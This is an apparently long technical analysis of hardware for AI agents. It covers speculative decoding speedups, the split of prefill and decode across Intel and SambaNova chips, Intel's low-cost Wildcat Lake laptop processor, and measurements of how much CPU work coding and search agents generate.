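| Model | Tokens per pass, fixed drafts | Speedup | Tokens per pass, trimmed drafts | Speedup |
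|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.65 | 1.22 | 3.09 | 1.40 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 3.94 | 1.28 | 3.55 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.57 | 1.44 | 3.04 | 1.80 |

The trimmed drafts produced fewer tokens per pass but were faster, so the number of accepted tokens is a poor measure of speed. Trimming removed about three quarters of the guesses, leaving around eight, so the last column is probably the fairer comparison with Intel's eight-token drafts. A speedup of 1.4 to 1.8 would raise the D270's limit for Kimi K2 from 47 tokens a second to 66–85. That is a useful gain, but an H200 NVL reaches 150 without drafting and can use drafting too.

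The speedup could still improve somewhat. Amankulov and Mamatin calculated the best speedup a program could achieve if it knew the correct text in advance and always chose the ideal draft length. On mathematical problems, it leveled off at about 2.3 times, with drafts averaging fewer than three tokens.

The outlook is better for coding agents and busy servers than these single-user results suggest. In Pan and colleagues' tests with 64 users, fixed drafts made code generation 2.4 times as fast but question answering 17% slower. Code is more predictable, so the large model accepts more guesses. A busy server already reads most of the experts in every pass, so an extra drafted token adds little reading. Eventually arithmetic becomes the limit. Crescent Island may do better at that point than the Nvidia A100 in those tests, because it has several times as much arithmetic for each byte of bandwidth,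 but Intel has published no test of this.

The results also depend on software. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that a token shared 36 to 49% of its experts with the previous one, against 6 to 12.5% under random routing. But in short passes, the programs Lan tested on an Apple computer and an Nvidia gaming card processed each token's experts separately, so they didn't benefit from this overlap. Changing them to read each expert only once helped only when a pass reached five to eight tokens, or not at all, because the new code used memory less efficiently. With a real draft model on the Apple computer, plain decoding was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts. Data center software is more refined, but Intel has to write and tune its own versions of these routines.

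Draft models can also struggle with the long texts that agents accumulate. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) reports that a new version of a popular drafting method gets up to twice as many tokens accepted on long contexts as the previous version, which suggests that long contexts hurt the older version considerably. The vLLM developers also released a draft model that uses the new version for Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2.

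### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Mohan and Jiang also call the chip "prefill optimized", and this description fits it better than either argument about decode. A 50,000-token prompt uses every expert in Kimi K2, so the card needs room for them all. But the card applies each expert to about 1,000 tokens, so it doesn't have to read them often. At the D270's peak rate, the arithmetic takes 2.5 seconds and reading all the weights once takes 0.7 seconds. Spreading the model over several cards doesn't change that ratio.

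The advantage is smaller later in an agent's work. When the tests finish and the agent has 2,000 new tokens to process, the arithmetic takes only 0.1 seconds, but the card still needs 0.7 seconds to read nearly all the weights. To use its arithmetic units fully, the card would have to process new input from about seven agents together, which a large service can arrange but an office with three agents can't.

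Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate machines. One machine reads the input and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over the network to another machine, which writes the output. Each machine can use hardware suited to its stage, and a long prompt no longer delays other users' output. Sending the 8.2 GB cache of the bug-fixing agent on Llama 3.3 70B over a 400-gigabit Ethernet link takes 0.16 seconds, compared with more than five seconds for prefill on a D270. The main drawback is that both machines have to store the weights, so the operator pays for the model's memory twice. Cheap memory on the prefill machine reduces that added expense.

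ServeTheHome suspected after the Hot Chips talk that Crescent Island might really be a prefill chip, because Intel was already sending other work to SambaNova. SambaNova calls its accelerators reconfigurable dataflow units (RDUs). Mohan and Jiang's overview of accelerators for agents lists SambaNova's SN50 chip alongside Intel's GPUs.

### Intel and SambaNova

The SN50 does the decoding in the design that Intel and SambaNova announced in April. SambaNova describes decode as a problem of moving data and designed its chips accordingly. According to Wccftech, the SN50 combines ordinary DRAM, including 2 TB of DDR5, with HBM and SRAM, the very fast memory that processors use for caches. Intel's partner for decode therefore relies on the expensive memory that Crescent Island does without, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bandwidth has become less important.

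The partnership has moved from a plan to a working system. At Computex in June, the two companies and the investment firm Cambium Capital unveiled an "agentic neocloud", a specialized cloud service for running agents. Intel (2026) included it in the program of a September conference. Peddie (2026), in *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads*, reports that the companies demonstrated the split at SC26 in November, running prefill on Intel's D-Series GPUs and decode on SN50 chips. Standard Ethernet connected the two, and the equipment was air-cooled, so it could go into existing data centers.

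But SambaNova doesn't depend on Intel's GPUs. It also plans to sell racks through the server maker Supermicro for use alongside Nvidia GPUs, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026). The initial plan covers 10,000 SN50 chips, but the companies have given no price, shipping date or benchmark of the combined system. Intel's CPUs have a more secure place in the partnership, since SambaNova is standardizing on Xeon 6.

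Other companies have reached similar designs. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Cerebras now uses AMD GPUs for prefill and its own very large chips for decode, which yields five times as many tokens per megawatt. That is the company's own figure, but the system is already in production. Nvidia planned a prefill chip called Rubin CPX to accompany its Rubin GPU, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel and SambaNova team up on heterogenous AI inference platform* reports that it isn't coming to market. That leaves a gap for a cheap prefill card, though Nvidia may have seen too little demand for one.

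A prefill card can speed up only part of the work. In six setups that SambaNova analyzed, decode took 75 to 97% of inference time, according to Nexithon Technologies. Even an infinitely fast prefill chip would therefore shorten the total by only 3 to 25%. SambaNova sells decode chips and has reason to stress that stage, but the estimates for Kimi K2 also show decode taking most of the time. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 3,000 on D270 cards, prefill takes at least 2.5 seconds and decode at least 64. The balance shifts toward prefill only for agents that read a great deal and write very little, such as one that searches long documents for a single fact.

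## Wildcat Lake: a low-cost chip for laptops and edge devices

The speed limits that apply to Crescent Island also apply to laptops. Wildcat Lake, which Intel sells as Core Series 3, reads its memory at about 60 GB a second, a twenty-fifth of the D270's rate. Intel still says the chip extends agentic AI "from the cloud to intelligent edge devices".

### A smaller Panther Lake

For its low-cost chips in Core Series 1 and 2, Intel reused Raptor Lake designs that were already years old, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Launches Core Series 3 “Wildcat Lake” Mobile Processors for Low-Cost Laptops* (2026). For Series 3, Intel instead made a smaller version of Panther Lake, its current premium laptop chip, with the same core designs and 18A process.

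| | Wildcat Lake | Panther Lake (largest versions) |
|---|---|---|
| P-cores | 2 | 4 |
| E-cores | 4 low-power | 8 standard, 4 low-power |
| Xe3 GPU cores | 2 | 12 |
| NPU | 17 TOPS | 50 TOPS |
| Memory bus | 64 bits | 128 bits |

TOPS stands for trillion operations per second. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a block of matrix-multiplication hardware that runs small AI models for long periods on little power. During a video call, for example, a model may have to separate the speaker from the background 30 times a second. The CPU could do that, but it would drain the battery faster and slow down other programs. TWiT.tv's *Intel Wildcat Lake Laptops Reviewed* (2026) lists such camera effects among the NPU's uses, along with tools in Paint and Photos that erase objects or remove backgrounds.

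The GPU is rated at up to 21 TOPS for AI, slightly more than the NPU, because Intel kept its XMX matrix engines. Intel originally wanted to remove them, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Core Series 3 (Wildcat Lake) CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

### Where the savings come from

Wildcat Lake's compute die is 38% smaller than Panther Lake's (Lilly, 2026, *Intel Details Wildcat Lake Cost Savings With 38% Smaller Compute Die*). It also contains the GPU, which Panther Lake has on a separate die. If 70% of Panther Lake's compute dies were free of defects, the yield formula would give 80% for Wildcat Lake's, and each wafer would produce about 1.8 times as many defect-free dies.

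Intel removed ray tracing, the fastest DisplayPort modes, some cache and half the memory bus. It also dropped the camera connection because laptop makers already attach webcams over USB (Rißka, 2026, *Intel Wildcat Lake*). The second die, which handles external connections, shrank by about 15%. TSMC makes it on N6, an older and much cheaper process than 18A.

Intel put Wildcat Lake's two dies side by side on an ordinary package substrate and linked them with UCIe, its first use of that standard in a processor. In Panther Lake, Intel uses its Foveros technology to attach the dies to a base die, which lets it combine different CPU and GPU dies. Wildcat Lake comes in only one combination, so it didn't need that flexibility. Intel also considered a single large die, but found two cheaper.

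The contacts for these links are about 110 micrometers apart, compared with 36 for Intel's advanced packaging, so the same area holds about a ninth as many. The link circuitry takes up 70% more space than Panther Lake's, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel also limited each wire to 8 billion transfers a second, half the speed of Diamond Rapids' links. The lower speed requires more wires, but errors are so rare at that speed that Intel could leave out the circuits for correcting or resending data.

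Battery life was a harder problem because many cheap screens can't store an image, so the chip has to keep sending it across the link even when nothing changes. A 1920 × 1200 screen at 60 images a second needs about 0.4 GB a second, less than a single wire can carry. Intel added a buffer that collects this data and sends it in bursts, so the link can idle in between.

### What the 29% figure means

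Intel sells some partly defective compute dies as cheaper models. A die with one bad P-core, for example, can become a Core 3 304, which has one P-core and one GPU core. The Core 3 305, for edge devices only, has no working NPU. Intel doesn't disable the low-power E-cores, the display circuits or the external connections, so it usually can't sell a die with a defect in one of those parts.

Accounts of the Hot Chips talk differ on how many dies this saves. ServeTheHome's live report describes "about 29% of compute dies" as recoverable, which seems to mean 29% of all those Intel makes. Digital Citizen's *Intel Wildcat Lake Cuts Platform Costs by Replacing Foveros* gives the figure as 29% of the dies with defects in the P-cores, GPU cores or NPU, while Hardware Compass' *Intel Core Series 3* (2026) applies it to defective dies in general.

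ServeTheHome's wording can't be true if more than 71% of the dies are flawless, because fewer than 29 of every 100 would be defective and available to recover. Hardware Compass' version is more plausible. If 80 of 100 dies are flawless, Intel would save about 6 of the other 20 and could sell 86. Recovery would then help, but less than the smaller die does. Customers also have to want the cheaper models, as Intel acknowledged in the talk.

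### Two different figures of 40 TOPS

In April, Intel advertised Core Series 3 with "up to 40 platform TOPS", but less than half of that comes from the NPU. CNX Software's *Intel Core Series 3 “Wildcat Lake” processor family launched for entry-level laptops* (2026) lists the fastest model with 21 TOPS in the GPU and 17 in the NPU. The CPU cores presumably supply the remaining two.

Microsoft requires 40 TOPS from the NPU alone for a Copilot+ PC, its label for computers that can run additional Windows AI features locally. One of these features is Recall, a searchable record of what has appeared on the screen. Wildcat Lake's NPU reaches less than half of that requirement, as ServeTheHome and Tom's Hardware's *Intel launches Wildcat Lake as Core Series 3* pointed out at launch.

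The shortfall should have little effect on how fast a chatbot generates text. With a model of 8 billion weights, the NPU needs about a thousandth of a second for the arithmetic of one token, while fetching the weights from memory takes 0.07 seconds even in a four-bit format. A Copilot+ NPU would take just as long to fetch them from the same memory, but it would speed up prefill, when the model processes the prompt.

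### Which models fit, and how fast they answer

The fastest memory that Wildcat Lake supports is LPDDR5X-7467. Its 64-bit bus moves 8 bytes per transfer:

8 bytes × 7,467 million = 59.7 GB a second

Laptops with replaceable DDR5 modules reach at most 51.2 GB a second, about a seventh less. The chip supports up to 48 GB of LPDDR5X or 64 GB of DDR5, but cheap laptops have far less. The Chuwi UniBook has 8 GB, which the owner can't upgrade, according to TechRadar's *I tested the Chuwi UniBook and found an affordable laptop*. At the upper end, Notebookcheck's *Lenovo launches new 15-inch lightweight laptop globally with 120 Hz display* describes a model with up to 32 GB.

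The estimates below assume that Windows and other programs need 6 GB and that the weights are in MXFP4.

| Model | Size of the weights | Laptop memory needed | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 1.6 GB | 8 GB | 37 |
| 8 billion weights | 4.3 GB | 16 GB | 14 |
| 14 billion weights | 7.4 GB | 16 GB | 8 |
| 30 billion weights, 3 billion used per token | 16 GB | 32 GB | 37 |

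Intel's *Decentralizing GenAI Inference* (2025) calls 20 to 30 tokens a second satisfactory for a chatbot. By that standard, a 16 GB laptop is fast enough for a 3-billion-weight model but too slow for one with 8 billion. The mixture-of-experts model in the last row suits this chip best, since a laptop usually has only one user, but it needs much more memory than a cheap laptop usually has.

Actual speeds will be lower. In MLPerf Client, a benchmark that then used a model with 7 billion weights, Intel measured 18.55 tokens a second on the NPU of a more expensive Core Ultra chip. That chip's memory bus is twice as wide as Wildcat Lake's, so Wildcat Lake would probably generate about nine tokens a second.

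### An agent on the laptop or in the cloud

The bug-fixing agent can run entirely on a Wildcat Lake laptop, but slowly. With an 8-billion-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B, reading the 50,000 tokens of source code takes at least 38 seconds on the GPU. The chip must then also read 3.3 GB of KV cache for every new token, which lowers the limit to about 8 tokens a second. A 40-token command takes five seconds. If the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits more than six minutes.

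On a 32 GB laptop, the mixture-of-experts model would need at least 14 seconds to read the code and about three and a half minutes for the reasoning. That might be acceptable for a job that runs unattended, but models of this size make more mistakes than the large ones in data centers, and each mistake can add another turn to the agent's work.

Most people who use an agent on such a laptop will probably rely on a model in the cloud. The laptop then runs only the loop program and the commands, and its NPU is unused. Sending the source code, about 200 KB of text, takes roughly a tenth of a second over an ordinary home connection, and the server's speed determines how quickly the answer arrives. The tests still run on the laptop's six cores, unless the service has its own sandboxes.

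Wildcat Lake and a five-year-old laptop are both suitable for this kind of agent. Intel claims that Wildcat Lake is up to 47% faster on a single core than such a laptop, which would shorten the test runs but not change what the agent can do. Intel's April launch results cover office work, photo editing, graphics, image recognition and battery use, but none involves an agent.

Intel calls the chip's abilities "Hybrid AI", which usually means dividing work between the device and the cloud. A small local model could transcribe speech or remove customers' names from a document before it goes to a larger model in the cloud. Such tasks are a more realistic use of 17 TOPS than running a whole agent, and doing them locally keeps some private data on the laptop.

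For edge devices, Intel compares Wildcat Lake with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. In Intel's *Performance Index*, the Core 7 350 detects objects in 154 images a second and the Jetson in 103, both at 15 watts. These results make Wildcat Lake a good candidate for a shop camera, but they are weak evidence of how well it would run agents. The Jetson has slightly more memory bandwidth, 68 GB a second in its original version, so it should generate text at least as fast. It also runs Nvidia's CUDA software, which many robotics developers already use.

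### Reviews and the MacBook Neo

The main competitor to Wildcat Lake laptops is Apple's MacBook Neo, a cheap laptop with the iPhone's A18 Pro chip. Notebookcheck's *Intel Wildcat is pretty tame* compared it with a Lenovo IdeaPad that uses the Core 7 350 and with the Core 7 150U, an older Intel chip that Wildcat Lake replaces. Higher scores are better.

| | Core 7 350 | Core 7 150U | MacBook Neo |
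|---|---|---|---|
| Geekbench 6, one core | 2,691 | 2,646 | 3,589 |
| Geekbench 6, all cores | 8,029 | 8,756 | 9,140 |
| Cinebench 2024, one core | 119 | 108.5 | 147 |
| Cinebench 2024, all cores | 456 | 432 | 416 |
| 7-Zip, all cores | 26,062 | 31,447 | – |

Apple's chip is 24 to 33% faster on one core, which affects how quickly a laptop responds in everyday use. Wildcat Lake is 10% faster at rendering on all cores. It improves little on its predecessor and is clearly slower at file compression. Chiappetta (2026), in *Lenovo IdeaPad Slim 3i Review*, partly blames the single memory channel for a weak result in another all-core test.

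The improvement is mainly in power use. Under a heavy graphics load, the IdeaPad drew 20 watts and a small desktop computer with the older chip drew 34, although the older chip was up to 35% faster. *Dell XPS 13 (2026) Review* (Chiappetta, 2026) also presents the chip as a challenge to Apple in efficiency.

Intel's own comparison is more favorable. Intel claims up to 25% better photo-editing performance than the MacBook Neo, but its *Performance Index* shows that the test laptop had 16 GB of memory and the Neo had 8 GB. Intel also let its chip use 21 watts continuously, above the standard 15. The comparison may be fair for buyers who can get 16 GB at a similar price, but the difference in memory makes it a poor measure of the processor.

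### Cheap chips and expensive memory

Hardware Compass reported in August that the first Wildcat Lake laptops would start at around $450. By October, TWiT.tv found some below $800 and the best-equipped ones close to $1,000. The IdeaPad that Notebookcheck tested cost about $1,000, while an earlier IdeaPad Slim 3 with an older Core i5, 16 GB of memory and a 512 GB drive was on sale for $650. Apple launched the MacBook Neo at $599.

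The price of memory explains much of the problem. Suppose a laptop maker paid $40 for 16 GB in 2025. At 4.5 times the price, the same memory costs $180, and the extra $140 could easily exceed what Intel saved on the processor. In *Entry-level Intel Core 3 304 Wildcat Lake processor details and benchmarks surface* (2026), CNX Software expected mini PCs that would once have cost about $200 to sell for around $400.

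Intel is also trying to lower the cost of the rest of the laptop. Its Project Firefly helps manufacturers build thinner and cheaper machines around Wildcat Lake, and *Intel explains how its Wildcat Lake CPU is 'reimagining' affordable laptops* (Allan, 2026) describes a plan to use parts suppliers from the phone industry. Manufacturers had more than 70 designs under way by August. But if they fit 8 GB because of memory prices, their laptops will have room only for the smallest language models.

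## How much of an agent's work runs on the CPU

A 256-core server processor for agents makes sense only if agents keep many cores busy. Since late 2025, several research groups have measured how long agents' tools take to run. The tools took a few milliseconds on some tasks and nearly 90% of the agent's running time on others. Tool time can overstate the load on the CPU, because a tool may be waiting for a disk, a website or another server.

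### The study that chip companies cite

The best-known measurements come from *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. Two of the five authors work for Intel and three are at Georgia Tech. They ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a 64-core Granite Rapids Xeon and Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPU, and the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace processor and the faster H200 GPU.

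| Task | Main tool | Tools' share of time, Xeon and RTX PRO 6000 | Tools' share of time, Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | Search through 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculation of 3D shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Questions about web pages | Summarizing program | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Bash commands and Python programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |
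| Math problems | Online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

The coding agent's tools took a larger share of the time on the second machine mainly because the H200 ran the model faster. If tools take 38 seconds and the model 62, a GPU three times as fast would raise the tools' share from 38% to 65%. Because GPUs have been improving faster than CPUs, this effect is the best argument for Intel's premise.

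Raj and colleagues also measured energy on the Grace machine, counting only what each chip used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61% of this energy in document search. In coding, it accounted for 10 to 16% with up to eight requests at a time and 33% with 128. Both chips drew about 140 watts when idle.

The highest figures depend on the choice of tools. The document search compared each question with every stored passage, whereas many services use an index that finds nearly the same passages with far less work. The web agent summarized pages with a conventional program on the CPU, although a language model on the GPU could have done it. The language models had at most 32 billion parameters, so they answered faster than the large models many coding agents use.

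Better scheduling also removed part of the bottleneck. On the Grace machine, the usual setting admitted up to 256 requests at once, which overloaded the CPU and left the GPU short of work. Lowering the limit to 64 raised the web agent's throughput at a high request rate by a factor of 1.7.

### Coding agents compute less than their tool time suggests

Coding agents are the best test of Intel's case, because they run compilers, tests and sandboxes, the work Intel intends Diamond Rapids to do. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 144 software tasks, using a 24-core Intel desktop processor. The model took 40 to 45% of the total time and tools took 13 to 24%. The remaining 31 to 48% went into starting the container and the agent, mostly into adjusting file ownership in container images of several gigabytes. An operator could avoid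 much of that delay by keeping containers ready.

The average CPU load was even lower, at 13.2% of one core for an agent using the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for one using GLM-4.7-Flash. Short peaks went above 175%, or nearly two cores.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat higher load on a rented server with 24 virtual AMD cores. In its coding tasks, tools took 39% of the time but average CPU use was only 22%, apparently of one core, so little more than half a core was busy on average while a tool ran. In one set of coding tasks, the disk was the bottleneck. Even at the lowest request rate, it was writing at close to its maximum of 207 MB a second, so more cores would mostly have sat idle.

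A test of clock speeds supports this. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, recorded an agent's work on 39 command-line tasks and replayed it on an Intel desktop chip, subtracting the time the model would have taken. They raised the clock of the P-cores from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz. If the remaining time had been pure computation, the tasks would have run 2.2 times as fast. The median task ran only 1.15 times as fast, which would fit if about a quarter of the time depended on the core's clock. The rest presumably went to downloads, disk access, fixed delays and the like. With eight agents running on eight cores, the speedup was 1.34, which would fit if nearly half of the time depended on the clock.

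Other studies found that the model takes an even larger share of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several popular programs for building agents and found that they spent 47 to 78% of their time waiting for the model and about 22 to 43% running tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model took most of the time in every workload, and that decode took most of the model's time. In the workflows in *Scepsy* (2026), tools and coordination took at most a few milliseconds. Those workflows chained several models together and hardly used tools, but many companies would still call them agents.

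*Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (Swain, 2026) describes a study by Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin in which one job led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. CPU use stayed low for long periods and then rose sharply when tools ran. The CPU and GPU both had spare capacity on average, but either could briefly hold up the other.

### Waiting that more cores can't shorten

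Choi and colleagues tested when extra cores help by increasing the cores available to the tools from two to eight, with a new request arriving every two seconds.

| Task | Local tools' share of time | Speedup with four times the cores |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 62% | 13.0 |
| Coding | 39% | 1.88 |
| Web search | 10.5% | 1.04 |

The speedup for document questions was larger than the increase in cores because, with only two cores, requests piled up in a queue. The web search agent spent about half its time waiting for outside websites and search services, so it gained almost nothing from extra cores. For coding, the speedup from extra cores fell from 1.88 to 1.09 when the model took three times as long to respond, because fewer test runs happened at the same time. Faster models therefore increase the need for cores.

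An agent's work outside the language model can also run on GPUs. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found that tools and environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them. One of the five, an automated research agent, spent 90% of its time running experiments. That time should not be counted as CPU demand, because the agent's sandboxes contained GPUs. Those GPUs were the main reason the sandboxes made up over 99% of the estimated cost.

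Operators can shorten some waits with software. In a search service that Chang and colleagues studied, repeated queries made up 67% of calls to the search engine. Storing earlier results cut total search time by 19%, a reduction that a faster processor couldn't have achieved.

### Feeding the GPU and running models on the CPU

Besides running tools, the CPU schedules requests and prepares text for the GPU. This usually takes little time, and Choi and colleagues found no noticeable bottleneck in the program that runs the agent's loop. The exception is when the GPU already has most of the text in its KV cache, because prefill is then very short and even a small delay in tokenization on the CPU leaves an expensive GPU idle. Adiletta and colleagues cite a measurement in which tokenization took up to 49% of the time before the first new token. A few fast cores are probably enough to prevent this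 delay.

Intel also wants Xeons to run smaller language models. None of the hardware studies above ran the agent's main model on a CPU, so they don't test that part of Intel's argument. Running these models on CPUs could add considerably to CPU demand, but operators could use GPUs instead.

### What 40% and 10% mean for a buyer

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, of which tools take 40 and the model 60. A CPU twice as fast cuts the tool time to 20 seconds and the task to 80, so the task runs 1.25 times as fast. If tools take only 10 of the 100 seconds, the same CPU saves 5 seconds and the task runs 1.05 times as fast.

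If 1,000 agents each keep one core busy 40% of the time, they need 400 cores on average, or 1.6 fully used Diamond Rapids processors. At 10%, they need 100 cores, less than half a processor.

| | CPU work is 40% of the time | CPU work is 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from a CPU twice as fast | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Speedup from an infinitely fast CPU | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Speedup from a GPU twice as fast | 1.43 | 1.82 |
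| Cores for 1,000 agents | 400 | 100 |
| Fully used Diamond Rapids processors | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The speedups hold only if the tools compute the whole time. If half of the 40 seconds is spent waiting for a website, doubling the CPU's speed saves only 10 seconds and the speedup falls to 1.11.

The core counts are averages, so demand will sometimes be higher. If the agents work independently, the number of busy cores should rarely exceed about 450 in the first case and 130 in the second. A large shared pool of cores therefore needs only a modest reserve. A small server with eight agents needs a proportionally larger one, since several agents may easily start their tests at the same time.

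Zheng and colleagues' measurements imply that 1,000 coding agents would need 76 to 132 cores on average. Choi and colleagues' measurements imply that they would need about 220, and that 1,000 agents searching documents would need about 860. Even the largest of these loads would need only 3.4 Diamond Rapids processors.

### Forecasts of one CPU per GPU

Several companies and banks expect agents to raise the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AI data centers. In the most quoted forecast, Bank of America expects one CPU for every four GPUs in training, one for every two in inference, and eventually close to one for one with agents (凤凰网, *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？*, 2026). gentic.news relays a JPMorgan summary of similar estimates from Intel and Arm. UBS thinks the number of CPU cores per GPU could rise fivefold, with Arm and AMD gaining more than Intel, according to Zafar's *Arm and AMD Poised to Eat Intel’s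 Lunch in Agentic AI Era*.

| Who made the claim | Claim | What they sell |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and Arm | 7–8 GPUs per CPU in training, 3–4 in inference, possibly more CPUs than GPUs for agents | CPUs and, in Arm's case, CPU designs |
| Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas | Four times the demand for CPUs | The same |
| Bank of America | About one CPU per GPU for agents | Banking and investment services |
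| UBS | Up to five times as many cores per GPU | Banking and investment services |

*The Great Rebalance*, from TrendForce, which sells market research, also describes a lasting shift toward CPUs. So does Connected Social Media's *The Rising CPU:GPU Ratio in AI Infrastructure*, a white paper that apparently comes from Intel's own IT department.

These forecasts are less independent than they appear. Arm advertises its processor by stating that CPU operations cause 90.6% of agents' delays, a figure it credits to Georgia Tech. The investment site I/O Fund cites the same research, by Georgia Tech and Intel, as a reason to expect higher CPU sales. A share of around 90% matches the most CPU-heavy tasks in that research, such as exact document search, but is far above what Raj and colleagues measured for coding.

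The ratio of CPUs to GPUs is also a poor measure of demand, because one CPU can have 64 cores and another 256. If an operator goes from one 64-core CPU per four GPUs to one 256-core CPU per GPU, cores per GPU rise from 16 to 256. Nvidia has sold the GH200, which pairs one CPU with one GPU, since 2023, before agents were widespread. It is the second machine in Raj and colleagues' tests.

The earlier example shows how many agents a GPU would have to serve at once to keep one 256-core Diamond Rapids busy. If agents spend 40% of their time on a core and the rest using the model, 256 busy cores correspond to 640 agents, and the GPU would have to serve the other 384. At 10%, it would have to serve 2,304. In Raj and colleagues' tests, GPU throughput largely leveled off at around 256 simultaneous requests, even with fairly small models. One 256-core processor per GPU is therefore conceivable for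 agents that use tools heavily, but it would leave most of the cores idle in many other services.

Power is another constraint. According to gentic.news, Arm expects data centers for agents to have about 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt, compared with 30 million today. Arm's 136-core chip has a 300-watt limit, or about 2.2 watts per core. At that rate, 120 million cores would use about 265 megawatts, more than a quarter of each gigawatt, not counting memory.

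Spending forecasts are more modest than talk of a one-to-one ratio of CPUs to GPUs suggests. Bank of America expects CPUs to make up about 10% of spending on data center systems in 2030, up from less than 7% in 2024 and 2025, and stresses that demand for GPUs will keep growing. It forecasts more than $210 billion in server processor spending in 2030, while I/O Fund quotes AMD's forecast as just over $120 billion. These estimates differ too much for either to be a safe basis for planning a factory.

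### What companies have bought so far

Until 2025, spending moved away from CPUs. According to Bank of America, AI accelerators' share of data center computing purchases rose from 26% in 2021 to 85% in 2025, while CPUs' share fell from 74% to 15%. Shrout, who formerly led data center marketing at Intel, recalls that customers politely dismissed the idea that Xeons could play a meaningful role in AI and regarded the CPU as a necessary expense in a GPU server.

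Public figures on how many CPUs and GPUs go into servers for agents are scarce, and the number of CPUs can't be inferred from Intel's 78% growth in data center revenue. Adiletta and colleagues mention one large example, a scheduling system for agents called SwarmX, which its developers evaluated on production equipment with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs. That is almost 1,000 cores per GPU, about as many as four Diamond Rapids processors have. It is unclear how many of those cores were doing work for agents.

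AMD has announced a rack for agents with an even higher ratio. It has up to 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs, or 2,048 cores per GPU, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*. The announcement is weaker evidence of what customers need than orders would be, because it reflects what AMD hopes to sell.

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) compared jobs started by coding agents with jobs started by people on a research computing cluster. The agents' jobs accounted for 29.1% of the CPU core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours, which means they used about 1.8 times as much GPU time per CPU core-hour as people's jobs did. Scientists use agents to train models and run simulations, so this cluster isn't typical of a coding service, but it shows that agents can also increase demand for GPUs through the tools they run.

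AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* argues for separate racks of CPU servers next to the GPU racks, rather than more CPUs in each GPU server. AMD would profit from that, but the bursts that researchers measured are a good technical reason for it. Agents all over the data center can share one pool of cores, and the operator can enlarge the pool without buying GPUs. Diamond Rapids would be better suited to such a pool than to hosting a few GPUs, where many of its cores could be idle.

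### Fast cores, many cores or more memory

A single agent benefits most from faster cores. When Adiletta and colleagues gave one agent four cores instead of one, the median task ran only 3 to 5% faster, because the agent mostly did one thing at a time. Doubling the speed of the memory changed the result by about 1%. A processor with fewer, faster cores could therefore be the better choice for a programmer waiting for one agent.

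The number of cores and the parts they share matter more when many agents run at once. With eight agents on eight cores, the median task took about 20% longer than with one agent on one core. Raising the clock speed of the shared cache and the connections between cores from 1 to 3 GHz made the eight agents 10 to 18% faster, but a single agent at most 5% faster. This supports Intel's decision to give Diamond Rapids a large shared cache, although a test on eight cores of a desktop chip can't show how 256 cores would behave.

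Operators may also be able to speed up agents by giving each one its own cores. In a test by Chang and colleagues, cited by Adiletta and colleagues, eight agents took 22% longer when they shared 128 cores than when each had its own 16. On Diamond Rapids, an operator could similarly assign each sandbox to a fixed group of cores within one block, so that the sandbox always uses the same cache.

Adiletta and colleagues found little benefit from SMT, the second thread per core that Diamond Rapids lacks. In one test with four agents, SMT made the median task 10% slower. But each agent had a core to itself, so the test is weak evidence of how SMT affects two busy agents sharing one.

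For coding agents, memory often runs out before cores do. Zheng and colleagues saw sandboxes that needed about 185 MB most of the time but briefly rose to 2 to 4 GB during tests. If the operator reserves enough memory for these peaks, the researchers' 128 GB machine can hold 32 to 64 agents, which they estimate would use less than 36% of its 24 cores. Reserving less is risky because the operating system may stop an agent that runs out of memory, and the agent would lose its work.

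*Beyond Energy* (2026) suggests an even larger memory allowance. Its tests gave each agent's container 1.5 logical cores and 12 GB of memory, based on observed use. A Diamond Rapids server with sixteen 64 GB modules would have room for 85 of these containers, which would use only 128 of its 256 cores. With 128 GB modules, it could hold 170 and use nearly all its cores. At 2026 memory prices, many buyers may choose a processor with fewer cores rather than fill a 256-core server with 128 GB modules.

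Software can reduce the memory each agent needs. Chang and colleagues examined nearly 179,000 real sessions from a single day and found that agents often waited minutes or hours between steps while their data stayed in memory. In their experiments, moving waiting sessions' data elsewhere cut memory use by a factor of 4.6. An operator who does this can fit more agents on each server, which makes the number of cores more likely to become the limit.
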